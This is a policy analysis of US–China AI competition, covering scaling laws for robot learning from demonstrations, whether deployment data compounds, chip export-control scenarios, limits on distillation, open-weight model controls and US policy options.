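In one task, a robot arm put a square peg into a square hole. When the gap between peg and hole was 10 millimetres, the exponent a was 0.72, so doubling the demonstrations cut failures by 39 percent. When the gap was 4 millimetres, the exponent was 0.19, and doubling the demonstrations cut failures by 12 percent.

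Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n

Here P is the gap, m and n are constants for that success rate, and c is the smallest gap the robot could manage with unlimited data. For the peg task c was 2.35 millimetres. The fitted constants give these approximate numbers of demonstrations, taking the logarithm as base 2, which makes the two formulas agree:

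| Gap | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 6 mm | 1,000 | 39,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

The last figure is a huge extrapolation, since the training sets contained hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, but it shows why a method that works for packing boxes may be hopeless for fitting small parts together, a common task in electronics. The researchers could lower c by adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations. A manufacturer close to the limit would therefore gain more from a better camera than from another year of recordings.

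The power law also gives a rough test of whether the loop can speed itself up, as Luong's word "compound" implies. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/a) times as much data in total. Suppose that each time failures halve, companies install u times as many machines, and that each machine supplies data at a constant rate. The time needed for the next halving then changes by a factor of

2^(1/a) ÷ u

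At a gap of 10 millimetres, 2^(1/a) is about 2.6. Companies would have to install 2.6 times as many machines after each halving to keep improving at the same pace, and more to speed up. At 4 millimetres, they would need 38 times as many. Returns in the AgiBot fleet were better than either figure implies, probably because the researchers selected the data with the model's failures in mind. Still, the loop would accelerate for long only if small gains in reliability greatly increased demand for factory equipment.

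Economists have found diminishing returns in commercial data too. In a 2019 paper on Amazon's sales forecasts, Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that a longer history for a product made its forecasts more accurate, but the gains shrank as the history grew. Having data on more products in the same category made almost no difference. If industrial inspection is similar, a manufacturer would learn from its own production lines but gain little from data on thousands of other companies' parts, and the size of China's manufacturing base would matter less than Luong supposes.

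### Whether gains carry over to other tasks

Training a robot on one task can make it worse at others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, using π0.5, the successor to π0, in simulated homes. The model practised between one and 144 tasks, each of which was to pick up one object in one scene, such as a ladle in a particular kitchen. Before practice, it succeeded at about 30 percent of the training tasks. After this practice, the researchers tested it in scenes and with objects it had not practised on.

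They compared three ways of learning from practice:

- copying the attempts that succeeded
- leaving the model unchanged, but training a second model, called a critic, to choose the best of 32 actions that it proposes
- using a critic to retrain the model itself.

After practicing a single task, the robot was worse with unfamiliar objects than before. When it practiced many varied tasks, the methods that used a critic raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 points with new objects. Methods that copied successful attempts generalized much less well. The AgiBot fleet's last training stage also copied successful attempts, though it selected them better, so its large gains on five tasks may be weak evidence that it would improve on others.

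The results also depended on what the robot had practised on. Practice with a spatula helped it pick up a knife, which needs a similar grip, but wine bottles were harder. The method that retrained the model with a critic did best overall, but even after 144 tasks it succeeded with wine bottles only 12 percent of the time, well below the original model. The method that left the model unchanged succeeded with them 44 percent of the time. In LIBERO, a second simulated test with more varied tasks, practice did not improve performance on unfamiliar tasks.

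Other researchers have also found that variety is worth more than repetition:

- *RoboPocket* (2026) cites an earlier finding that new environments and objects help a robot cope with unfamiliar places much more than extra demonstrations in the same scene.
- *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that the variety of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations of each.
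- In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), a simulated robot that stacked cups stopped improving as demonstrations increased in a fixed set of scenes. When the researchers instead spread 1,000 demonstrations over more scenes, from 10 up to 1,000, it kept improving.
- Variety has diminishing returns too. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested training sets with between one and 16 objects, and each additional object helped less than the one before.

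A single factory is a poor source of varied data, because engineers try to keep the parts, lighting and movements on a production line the same to make production reliable. A robot that packs the same phone a million times gives its developer a lot of data about packing that phone, but little about other tasks. China's factories taken together are extremely varied, but a developer can use that variety only if many companies supply data in a form that one model can learn from. An hour of recording in a shop, warehouse or home may be more useful than an hour in a factory.

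Some evidence suggests that data from one use can help with another in the same field. Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies with police contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later developed more commercial software than those with access to less. But the government and commercial uses were closely related, since both involved recognising faces. The robot experiments covered only physical tasks, and give no reason to think that data from packing phones would make a language model better at programming or mathematics.

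### Alternatives to deployment

*SimScale* (2026) casts doubt on Luong's claim that synthetic data can't replace data from real use, at least for handling objects. It describes software that builds simulated objects and generates robot movements from a single human demonstration. Models trained with 10 simulated objects and one demonstration did better on average than rival methods with 40 objects and 120 demonstrations. The researchers tested the models on real objects without further training.

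Developers can also collect real data without selling robots. *RoboPocket* used a phone-based system to record people arranging a computer mouse and mouse pad in 32 indoor and outdoor settings. AgiBot's open dataset, AgiBot World, contains more than a million recordings covering over 200 tasks, but people collected them by operating about 100 robots at a purpose-built site. The dataset therefore shows that China can organise data collection on a large scale, which is a different advantage from having many robots already at work.

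Chinese local governments have helped to set up similar centres, which suit a developer that needs variety because staff can change the objects and the room every hour. But their labour costs are high, and if every new skill requires more operators, those costs don't fall as they would if deployment itself supplied the data.

Simulation produces training data for robots with computing instead of workers and physical machines, so a country that relied on it heavily would need more chips. Export controls would then affect robotics more than if developers collected data from machines in use.

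### How much data Chinese industry supplies

China has many industrial robots, but their number is a poor measure of how much useful training data they produce. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54 percent of the world total, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. China had more than two million in operation. Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. They don't run a model that could learn from experience, and many have no camera.

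Robots that do run such models are much rarer. Graylin and colleagues report that Unitree made 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids and 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Chan reports that the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are experimenting with humanoids on assembly lines. Unitree still does about 80 percent of its own assembly work by hand. The company wants to automate this work but finds the current process adequate for the number of robots it makes.

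#### Adoption targets and measured use

China's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are for use, so a company could count toward them by buying a chatbot subscription that produces no data it can train on.

Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in China and 28.3 percent in the United States used AI in late 2025, and notes that Microsoft's coverage of China was weaker. China's daily token use nearly quadrupled over the next six months, but this increase doesn't show how many more people use AI, because a single agent can process as many tokens as hundreds of people chatting.

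Other sources give a more favourable picture. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, described local adoption of language models as high, though they also thought hardware problems were preventing wider deployment. Microsoft's estimate covers individual users and would not count a camera that inspects parts, so it is weak evidence against Luong's argument about industry. The official figure of more than 30 percent for larger manufacturers is more relevant, but it includes companies that use AI whether or not they keep the data.

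#### The Guangdong factory

Luong's main example of the loop is a factory in Guangdong where data from high-definition cameras "enabled AI to improve quality inspection". The factory cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year.

The example comes from a speech by an executive at Huawei, which sells the 5G networks that such cameras use. Huawei (2025) describes the case in two sentences, without naming the factory, and says that putting AI algorithms into the cameras improved product quality and lowered costs. It gives no figures for how often the system missed defects before and after, and does not describe anyone retraining the algorithms on the images.

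The case is evidence that AI inspection can pay for itself, which would encourage other factories to install it, but it isn't evidence that data from the factory then improved the model. To show that, Huawei would have to use the same set of parts to compare the first version with a later one trained on the factory's own images.

#### Getting companies to share

China has tried to turn data into something companies can own, value and trade. The government named data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and set up a National Data Administration in 2023. The finance ministry issued accounting standards the same year that allow companies to list qualifying data on their balance sheets as intangible assets or inventory. Luong describes China as the first country with national standards of this kind.

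Listing data as an asset on its balance sheet gives a company a reason to find out what data it has and keep it organized. The listing doesn't make the data useful for training, and it may discourage sharing if the data is worth more when competitors can't get it. The recorded value is also financial, so it can be high for customer records that are useless for training a robot.

In 2025, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie called China's high-quality data fragmented and scattered, and he considered this one of the main obstacles to better Chinese models. The problem remained in July 2026, when Ran Guo attended industry conferences in Beijing and Shanghai. Guo reports in the collection by Graylin and colleagues that companies' datasets differ in ownership, structure, format and labelling. Several speakers recommended choosing a use before working out which data it needs, which suggests that many organisations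 have been collecting data without a use in mind.

Companies are reluctant to put their most important data into shared facilities, so some speakers proposed a pool for each industry, with common formats. This would address the right problem, because robots learn more from varied data than from many copies of the same scene. But manufacturers would still have to believe that they would gain more from a pool than their competitors would.

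China's legal limits on sharing personal data restrict large apps such as WeChat and Alipay. They should affect factories much less than hospitals or shops, because photographs of machine parts usually contain no personal information.

Deployment data is most likely to improve models inside one large company that owns many similar machines and can label the results, such as a carmaker or robot maker with its own fleet. AgiBot could combine data from 96 robots because it controlled all of them. The United States has companies like this too, including Tesla and Amazon, so China's advantage would depend on having more of them, or on persuading smaller manufacturers to pool their data.

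### Whether the deployment-and-data loop needs new base models

The Chinese robot experiments don't fit well with Luong's suggestion that the advantage from deployment could grow independently of the frontier race. InternVLA-M1, from Shanghai AI Lab, started from a small Alibaba language model. The AgiBot fleet started from π0, a model that the American company Physical Intelligence built on a Google vision-language model and later published. The largest Chinese demonstration of learning from deployment therefore depended on American pre-training.

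A base model also determines which tasks a robot can begin to learn, because a robot that learns from its own successes has to succeed sometimes. Korniak and colleagues chose tasks that π0.5 could already sometimes do, because practice on harder ones would have taught it little. The AgiBot researchers overcame this problem with human demonstrations and corrections, which raised average success to 81 percent before the robots began learning from their own work. A better base model would reduce the human labour needed at the start and let companies try harder tasks.

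A newer base model can help more than extra data, even when a developer has plenty of both. ByteDance's video-description model improved more from switching to a newer Alibaba base model than from tripling the training data. Nobody has published the same comparison for robots at work. A good test would be to train π0 and π0.5 on identical data from one robot fleet, then train both again on twice as much.

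#### How much computing the robots need

Slower training at the frontier would not necessarily hold robots back by the same amount, because their base models are so much smaller. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 language models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives

6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

This is about a tenth of the compute DeepSeek-V3 needed for training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H20s could finish the training in about two months. Chinese companies have far more H20s than that, so the controls can't prevent them from training models of this size.

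The controls could still affect the quality of small models. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones, so a delay in large models can eventually delay small ones too. Robot developers may also come to want much larger base models for planning long tasks. If they do, they will face the same chip shortage as chatbot companies.

Learning from the robot fleet took few chips. The AgiBot experiment used 48 Nvidia A800s in a data centre to run the robots' model and train it. Together, these chips have about the same arithmetic speed as 15 H100s or 100 H20s. Chinese companies still have many A800s from before the October 2023 rule, and could do the same work with H20s.

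At that ratio of one A800 to two robots, even a million robots would need only about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese companies' compute in April 2026. The 160,000 figure is crude, because larger robot models would need more compute per robot, while running the models on the robots themselves would reduce the number of data-centre chips needed.

These figures partly contradict Graylin's view that robot software is the layer most exposed to limits on compute. Training a robot model on data from a fleet of robots is not very exposed at its current scale. Pre-training better base models and generating data in simulation are more exposed, and robot developers may need both as they move beyond a few well-defined tasks.

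Open models from other countries weaken the connection further. Even if export controls delayed every Chinese base model by six months, AgiBot could still download the latest model Physical Intelligence or Google had published. American developers' decisions about what to publish could therefore affect Chinese robots as much as chip controls do.

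## Policy options for chips, models and data

The US government could act on the chips that Chinese companies use, on the models they build with, or on the machines and data that come later. Nearly all its actions so far, and most of the bills before Congress, concern chips. Measures on deployment and data are mostly proposals. The most promising of these would help American companies collect useful data but would do little to stop Chinese companies from collecting theirs.

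### Denying chips or selling them on conditions

Under a policy of denial, the US government refuses licences for advanced chips and also tries to end smuggling and renting. Under conditional sales, Chinese companies can buy or rent American chips within limits, and the government hopes they will stay dependent on American technology. Current policy mixes the two. The November rule restricts renting, but officials still review H200 applications case by case.

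#### Anthropic's case for denial

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made an early version of its argument in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The company expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive advantage, so controls would be most valuable if imposed immediately. It also cited an estimate that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could face training costs ten times as high. So far the extra cost of using Chinese chips seems smaller, since Nvidia's B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT.

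Anthropic supported its case with Epoch AI's finding that, since late 2021, training compute had grown about threefold a year at Chinese labs and fivefold at American ones. But the slowdown in China began before the first chip rule, in October 2022, which weakens this evidence. Something else must have started the slowdown, even if the controls prolonged it.

More recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But if only American companies slow down, Chinese ones catch up. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many others conclude that the United States can risk pacing its own development only if it slows China at the same time.

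The urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A few months could matter a great deal if whoever fully automates this work first gains a decisive lead, but much less if the effects arrive gradually.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's argument for pacing can withstand the first question, because American labs would only need enough of a lead to use some of it for safety. The second is harder to answer, because a Chinese government that believed it was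 about to lose permanently would have little reason to slow down too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that favouring export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it would gain commercially from the controls it recommends.

#### Jensen Huang's case for selling

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Nvidia's board has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance.

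On December 1, Huang argued to two House committees in favor of chip sales to China. He said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected Chinese market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this with 5G, where Huawei became a leading global supplier of networks.

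The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China depends on how hard it is to switch to another supplier. The more software Chinese developers write for Nvidia's chips, the more work it takes to move to Huawei's. Huawei also gets less revenue for research and fewer customers to find faults in its chips. The Cipher Brief describes the Trump administration's conditional sales as a way to keep some leverage, but it also reports the fear that American companies might be financing the Chinese AI that will replace them.

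Huang was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. He does not mention Huawei or ask for more sales to China in the written statement.

Brookings defended the H200 decision differently, arguing that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being near and that AI progress had plateaued. Models have advanced very quickly since then, so the main premise of this defence no longer holds, but Huang's defence doesn't rely on that premise.

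The bigger problem for Huang is that Beijing also restricts Nvidia's sales in China. H200 shipments to China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200 products it had licences for, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion. The Chinese government is therefore already partly protecting Huawei's home market. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 have also given Chinese buyers good reason to keep a second supplier.

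Renting chips to Chinese customers through the cloud would give the US government better leverage than selling them the chips, because a cloud company can close an account in a day, while a chip in China keeps working for years.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated how each approach would change the gap between the total AI compute installed in the United States and the total compute available to Chinese firms.

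In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing and channels Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress control remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Rhodium Group models each scenario with both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

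| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (up from 6) | 17 times | 5 times |

Both scenarios assume that the government closes off smuggling and unregulated renting, which Rhodium Group calls back doors. The transactional scenario therefore involves stricter enforcement than in 2025. In that scenario, American cloud companies are the approved route, and nobody will use them if the unapproved routes stay open.

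The simple model of the lag converts these ratios into months. If compute and methods together improve 15-fold a year, strict enforcement would put Chinese developers about two and a half months further behind in 2027 than the transactional approach would. By 2030 the difference would be a little over five months if Chinese production is weak and a little over two if it is strong. If growth slows, as it probably must at some point, each ratio corresponds to a longer lag. At sixfold a year, for example, the 2030 difference with weak Chinese production would be eight months.

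This is a modest gain for Anthropic's purposes. Two or three extra months in 2027 would allow American labs to pause briefly or to work slightly more slowly over a year or two, but not to halt for long. The estimate is crude because it uses national totals, whereas a lab trains on the chips it can get for one run. A Chinese lab that loses its only cluster of modern Nvidia chips could be delayed longer than the ratios imply.

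The choice of policy also matters less by 2030 than Chinese chip production does. Under strict enforcement, the gap is 17 if production is weak and 5 if it is strong. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory affect that production, but neither scenario varies those controls separately.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two is most likely, because Washington fears retaliation and Trump's advisers gain and lose influence. The fear is reasonable, because in 2025 China twice restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate each layer of the competition and find that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud services, while China dominates critical raw materials.

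### Whether denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance

Huang objects that denying China chips strengthens Huawei, and this view has some support. Kyle Chan agrees that the controls pushed Beijing to develop a domestic chip industry faster, and Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the year to mid-2026.

But China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. The government set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip after Washington had allowed them again, the opposite of what we would expect if American refusals were the main reason for self-reliance.

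The technical gap hasn't shrunk. David Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He attributes much of the gap to the controls. According to Anthropic's 2025 comment, computing per watt improved by 14 percent in Huawei's Ascend line between 2019 and the 910C, and by 167 percent in Nvidia's line between the A100 and the GB200.

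These comparisons are about the quality of each chip, but Huang's warning is mostly about scale. Huawei could sell enormous numbers of mediocre chips to customers who have no alternative.

US controls on finished chips leave more demand for Huawei, while controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what Huawei can make. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August, and memory is the tightest limit on production, so extra demand probably can't raise output much at the moment. It could still raise investment, which would affect output in a few years. A government worried about Chinese self-reliance could therefore sell some chips and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools.

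Suppose Huang is completely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production strong and a transactional policy would have kept it weak. On Rhodium Group's figures, the compute gap in 2030 would then be 5 under either policy, but it would have been wider in 2027 under strict enforcement. If enforcement strengthens Chinese production by any less than this assumes, it would also produce a wider gap in 2030.

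The two figures of five aren't equivalent, however. Under the transactional approach, some of China's compute would be in American companies' data centres, and Washington could cut off access to it. Under enforcement, China would own nearly all of its compute and have a large industry that was still growing. So the self-reliance argument is mainly about the 2030s. It should persuade people who expect AI to develop over decades, but it has little force for anyone who agrees with Anthropic that the next few years will be decisive.

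### Making chip controls work

Denying chips and renting them out under licence both require the government to know where the chips are. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that enforcers can track large numbers of them. It adds that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries, and that foreign companies supply what American firms can't when allied governments have looser rules. It also says that American firms bear compliance costs and may lose market share.

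The first weeks of the November rule suggest that companies will help enforce it if they are frightened enough. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't ship servers already on order, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have put loans on hold. Companies have reacted quickly even though officials may still amend the rule, and their reaction also hurts buyers with no connection to China.

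Nvidia has its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which it plans to extend to more than 100,000 chips at cloud companies outside the United States. That is less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang accepted at the Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules.

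#### Bills before Congress

Both parties want tighter controls. At Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee hearing, Republican chairman Tim Scott said the door to China "must be slammed shut", and senior Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profits before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

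Nanos and colleagues name two bills as the next ones to watch:

- The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to the remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it in January 2026.
- The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking equipment. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions, and let Washington restrict their companies' sales if they did not.

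The first bill would fill a gap in the November rule because, as Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. A law on remote access would also work in either of Rhodium Group's scenarios, because a government that can license renting can refuse everyone or approve only the customers it chooses.

The MATCH Act would address the American Action Forum's complaint about looser allied rules. It targets Chinese chip production, which has the largest effect on the gap in 2030. Its main drawback is diplomatic, because it threatens companies in countries whose help Washington needs.

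Congress has considered at least three other approaches. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips much as it can block arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. The H200 policy now includes a similar condition, and putting American customers first is one of Huang's principles, so the two sides are close on this point.

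Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one. Democrats won both chambers in November, but tighter chip controls have support in both parties, so the change of Congress may delay these bills more than it endangers them.

### Limiting what Chinese labs learn from American models

Stopping distillation might slow Chinese labs more than any of the chip measures. Epoch AI's loose guess implies that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five. If so, ending it completely would add five to seven months to Chinese labs' lag, at least twice what strict enforcement of chip controls would add in 2027. Nobody can end distillation completely, but the comparison shows why American labs care so much about it.

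Labs can check who their customers are, limit how much each account uses, look for suspicious patterns of questions, and hide a model's reasoning from customers. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025. Companies set these rules themselves and enforce them through their terms of service.

Distillation is hard to detect because a distiller looks a lot like a customer. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil a model such as DeepSeek's R1. Spread over 10,000 accounts, that is 400,000 tokens each, which a busy programmer's coding agent might produce in a few days. Resellers make detection harder still, since a lab may not know who is behind the requests. But a lab could still benefit from catching only some distillers' accounts. A distiller that must buy thousands of accounts and loses many of them will collect less data and get it later, after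 the model has become less valuable to copy.

The government can also impose much blunter controls. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026, that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, Americans included.

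The directive treated using a model over the internet as an export, which is hard to reconcile with the bureau's older advice that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The directive also shows that a rule based on nationality is a poor way to stop distillation, at least until labs know who their users are. A narrower rule could exempt ordinary customers by requiring checks only for accounts above a certain volume of use.

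### Controlling open-weight models

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. This is partly because anyone can copy a file, and partly because American export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has already made public. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule therefore controlled only certain closed weights.

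The US government has even less control over Chinese open-weight models, because a Chinese lab doesn't need an American licence to publish from China. The government could try to make Hugging Face, an American company, remove the files, but Alibaba runs its own model library, ModelScope, and anyone who has already downloaded a model would keep it. Such an order would probably also face a free-speech challenge in American courts.

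Controls are useful only before a model is published. The government can limit the chips a lab trains on or attach conditions to them. The H200 policy, for example, places a condition on transferring model weights, though Chinese labs can avoid it by training on other chips.

Sanctioning the developer hasn't worked so far. Luong notes that the Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, which made it hard for American suppliers to deal with the company. The sanction may have made Z.ai's training more expensive, but the company has kept publishing new models.

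#### Bans on government use

A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying or using a product. In the defence law of December 2025, Congress told the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. A bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would extend the ban to other federal agencies and to AI from China and other adversaries.

The strongest argument for these bans is security. An agency that sends documents to DeepSeek's own service sends them to China, and a model might contain undiscovered faults. The first risk disappears if an American company runs the published weights on its own computers, so a careful law would distinguish DeepSeek's service from copies hosted this way. The bans don't affect Chinese factories, but they could slightly reduce the prestige and foreign use of Chinese models, particularly if allied governments adopted similar bans.

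Low prices give American companies a strong reason to keep using Chinese models. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the index Luong uses, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

#### Restrictions on hosting

Sam Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the American lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. Washington could forbid American cloud companies to offer these models, which would deny Chinese labs some licence revenue and a good deal of influence.

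A ban on American companies hosting Chinese models could give Chinese developers more data. When an American company hosts a Chinese model, it receives the customers' questions and the record of what worked. Under a ban, some of those customers might move to the developer's own service, and the developer would get that data instead. American hosting is therefore one of the better arrangements available for anyone worried that Chinese developers will use deployment data to improve their models.

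#### Support for American open models

The other way to reduce dependence on Chinese models is to offer better ones. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models, and Huang told the Senate that such models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. The government could give developers of open models computing time, pay for shared training data, or prefer open models when it buys AI for research.

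An effort to produce a leading American open model seems to have a fair chance of success, because the obstacle is mostly a commercial choice. American companies have the chips but keep their best models closed. In early December, the best American open model was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. One publicly funded training run of 10²⁶ operations would be larger than any Chinese run in the public record.

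Chinese companies can also download any model that Americans can download. AgiBot, for example, built its fleet experiment on π0, which an American company had published. A very good American open model would give Chinese manufacturers a better base for their own deployment and help any lab that studied it catch up. Supporters of open models can answer that Chinese manufacturers already have strong Chinese models, so they would gain less from another one than American companies and universities would. This argument is convincing for language models but less so for robot models, where American developers still seem to be ahead.

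A developer also can't withdraw an open model after publishing it, even if testers discover a month later that it is dangerously good at cyberattacks.

#### Limits imposed by Beijing

In July, the Chinese government was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. If adopted, these limits would stop new Chinese model weights from reaching the rest of the world, which American export controls can't do.

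Limiting foreign access to the newest Chinese models would weaken the training loop that Luong describes, since foreign developers would no longer adapt those models and publish what they learned. Chinese factories would keep their access, so the deployment-and-data loop inside China would continue. American companies that rely on cheap Chinese models would have to use older versions or pay more, which is another reason to have American open models ready. A limit might also persuade more foreign governments that depending on Chinese AI is risky, which may make Beijing hesitate.

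### Slowing China's deployment-and-data loop

The US government has few good ways to slow learning inside Chinese factories, because the machines are in China, their owners are Chinese, and the models often run on small computers that don't need an export licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could lower the threshold for chips not intended for data centres. The threshold would have to fall from a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 to about 1,100 to restrict Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, and that would also restrict many gaming cards. Horizon Robotics already sells Chinese customers a faster chip than Orin, so the main result would probably be more business for Horizon.

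Restricting the foreign foundries that make Chinese edge chips would hurt more. If Chinese designers of car and robot chips had to move to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited advanced production, leaving fewer wafers for AI processors. This may be the only measure on the list that would slow both loops. It would also be a large escalation against civilian products. Officials have justified the chip controls on military grounds, which are hard to apply to family cars, and the ban would give China's carmakers a strong reason to finance more domestic chip factories.

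#### Restrictions on Chinese machines

Some restrictions on connected machines are already law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security banned the sale of cars with Chinese software for connectivity or automated driving from the 2027 model year, and cars with Chinese connectivity hardware from the 2030 model year. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots and industrial machinery, a step that can lead to tariffs. The American Security Robotics Act, a bipartisan bill, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots, including humanoids.

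The strongest argument for these measures is again security. A robot with cameras in an American warehouse could record the building, and its maker could perhaps disable the robot. The measures also preserve a market for American robot makers, who would otherwise have to compete with much cheaper machines. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in connected devices, so without some protection American developers might never have enough robots at work to learn from.

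The restrictions would do very little to deprive Chinese developers of data. Even if Chinese companies had made every industrial robot installed in the United States in 2024 and received data from them all, they would have added only about 12 percent to what they could collect from robots installed in China that year. American data might be unusually valuable because it comes from different buildings and products than Chinese data, but the same is true of data from Europe, Brazil or Thailand, which an American ban doesn't cover.

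Banning Chinese robots also hurts American users. A manufacturer that can't buy a cheap Chinese robot may buy an expensive American one or put off automating. If it puts off automating, the United States collects less data.

#### Reciprocal access to data

One of Luong's suggestions is reciprocal data access, under which the United States would let Chinese companies collect or use data from America only on terms like those American companies get in China. China currently requires a security review before companies send data it considers important out of the country, and foreign carmakers such as Tesla store the data from their Chinese cars in China. But anyone in China can download a great deal of American data.

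Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted transfers to China of large sets of sensitive personal data, such as health records, genetic data and precise locations. The restrictions do not cover readings from a production line.

Reciprocity would work best where American companies already run machines in China. Tesla and American manufacturers with Chinese plants could train on much more varied data if Beijing let them send their Chinese data to the United States. But Washington has little to offer in return, because few Chinese machines operate in the United States and the vehicle rule will reduce their number. It could offer access to published datasets, but it would have to restrict them first, which would hurt the American researchers who use them most. Beijing might well decide that its own industrial data is worth more than anything Washington offers. The demand for reciprocity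 would then mainly give Washington a public reason for restrictions it wanted anyway.

### Building an American deployment-and-data loop

Luong's other suggestions would be useful regardless of what China does. They include common standards for industrial data, better measurement of how companies use AI, and a manufacturing programme similar to the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to train AI for research using the government's scientific data and the supercomputers at the Department of Energy's laboratories.

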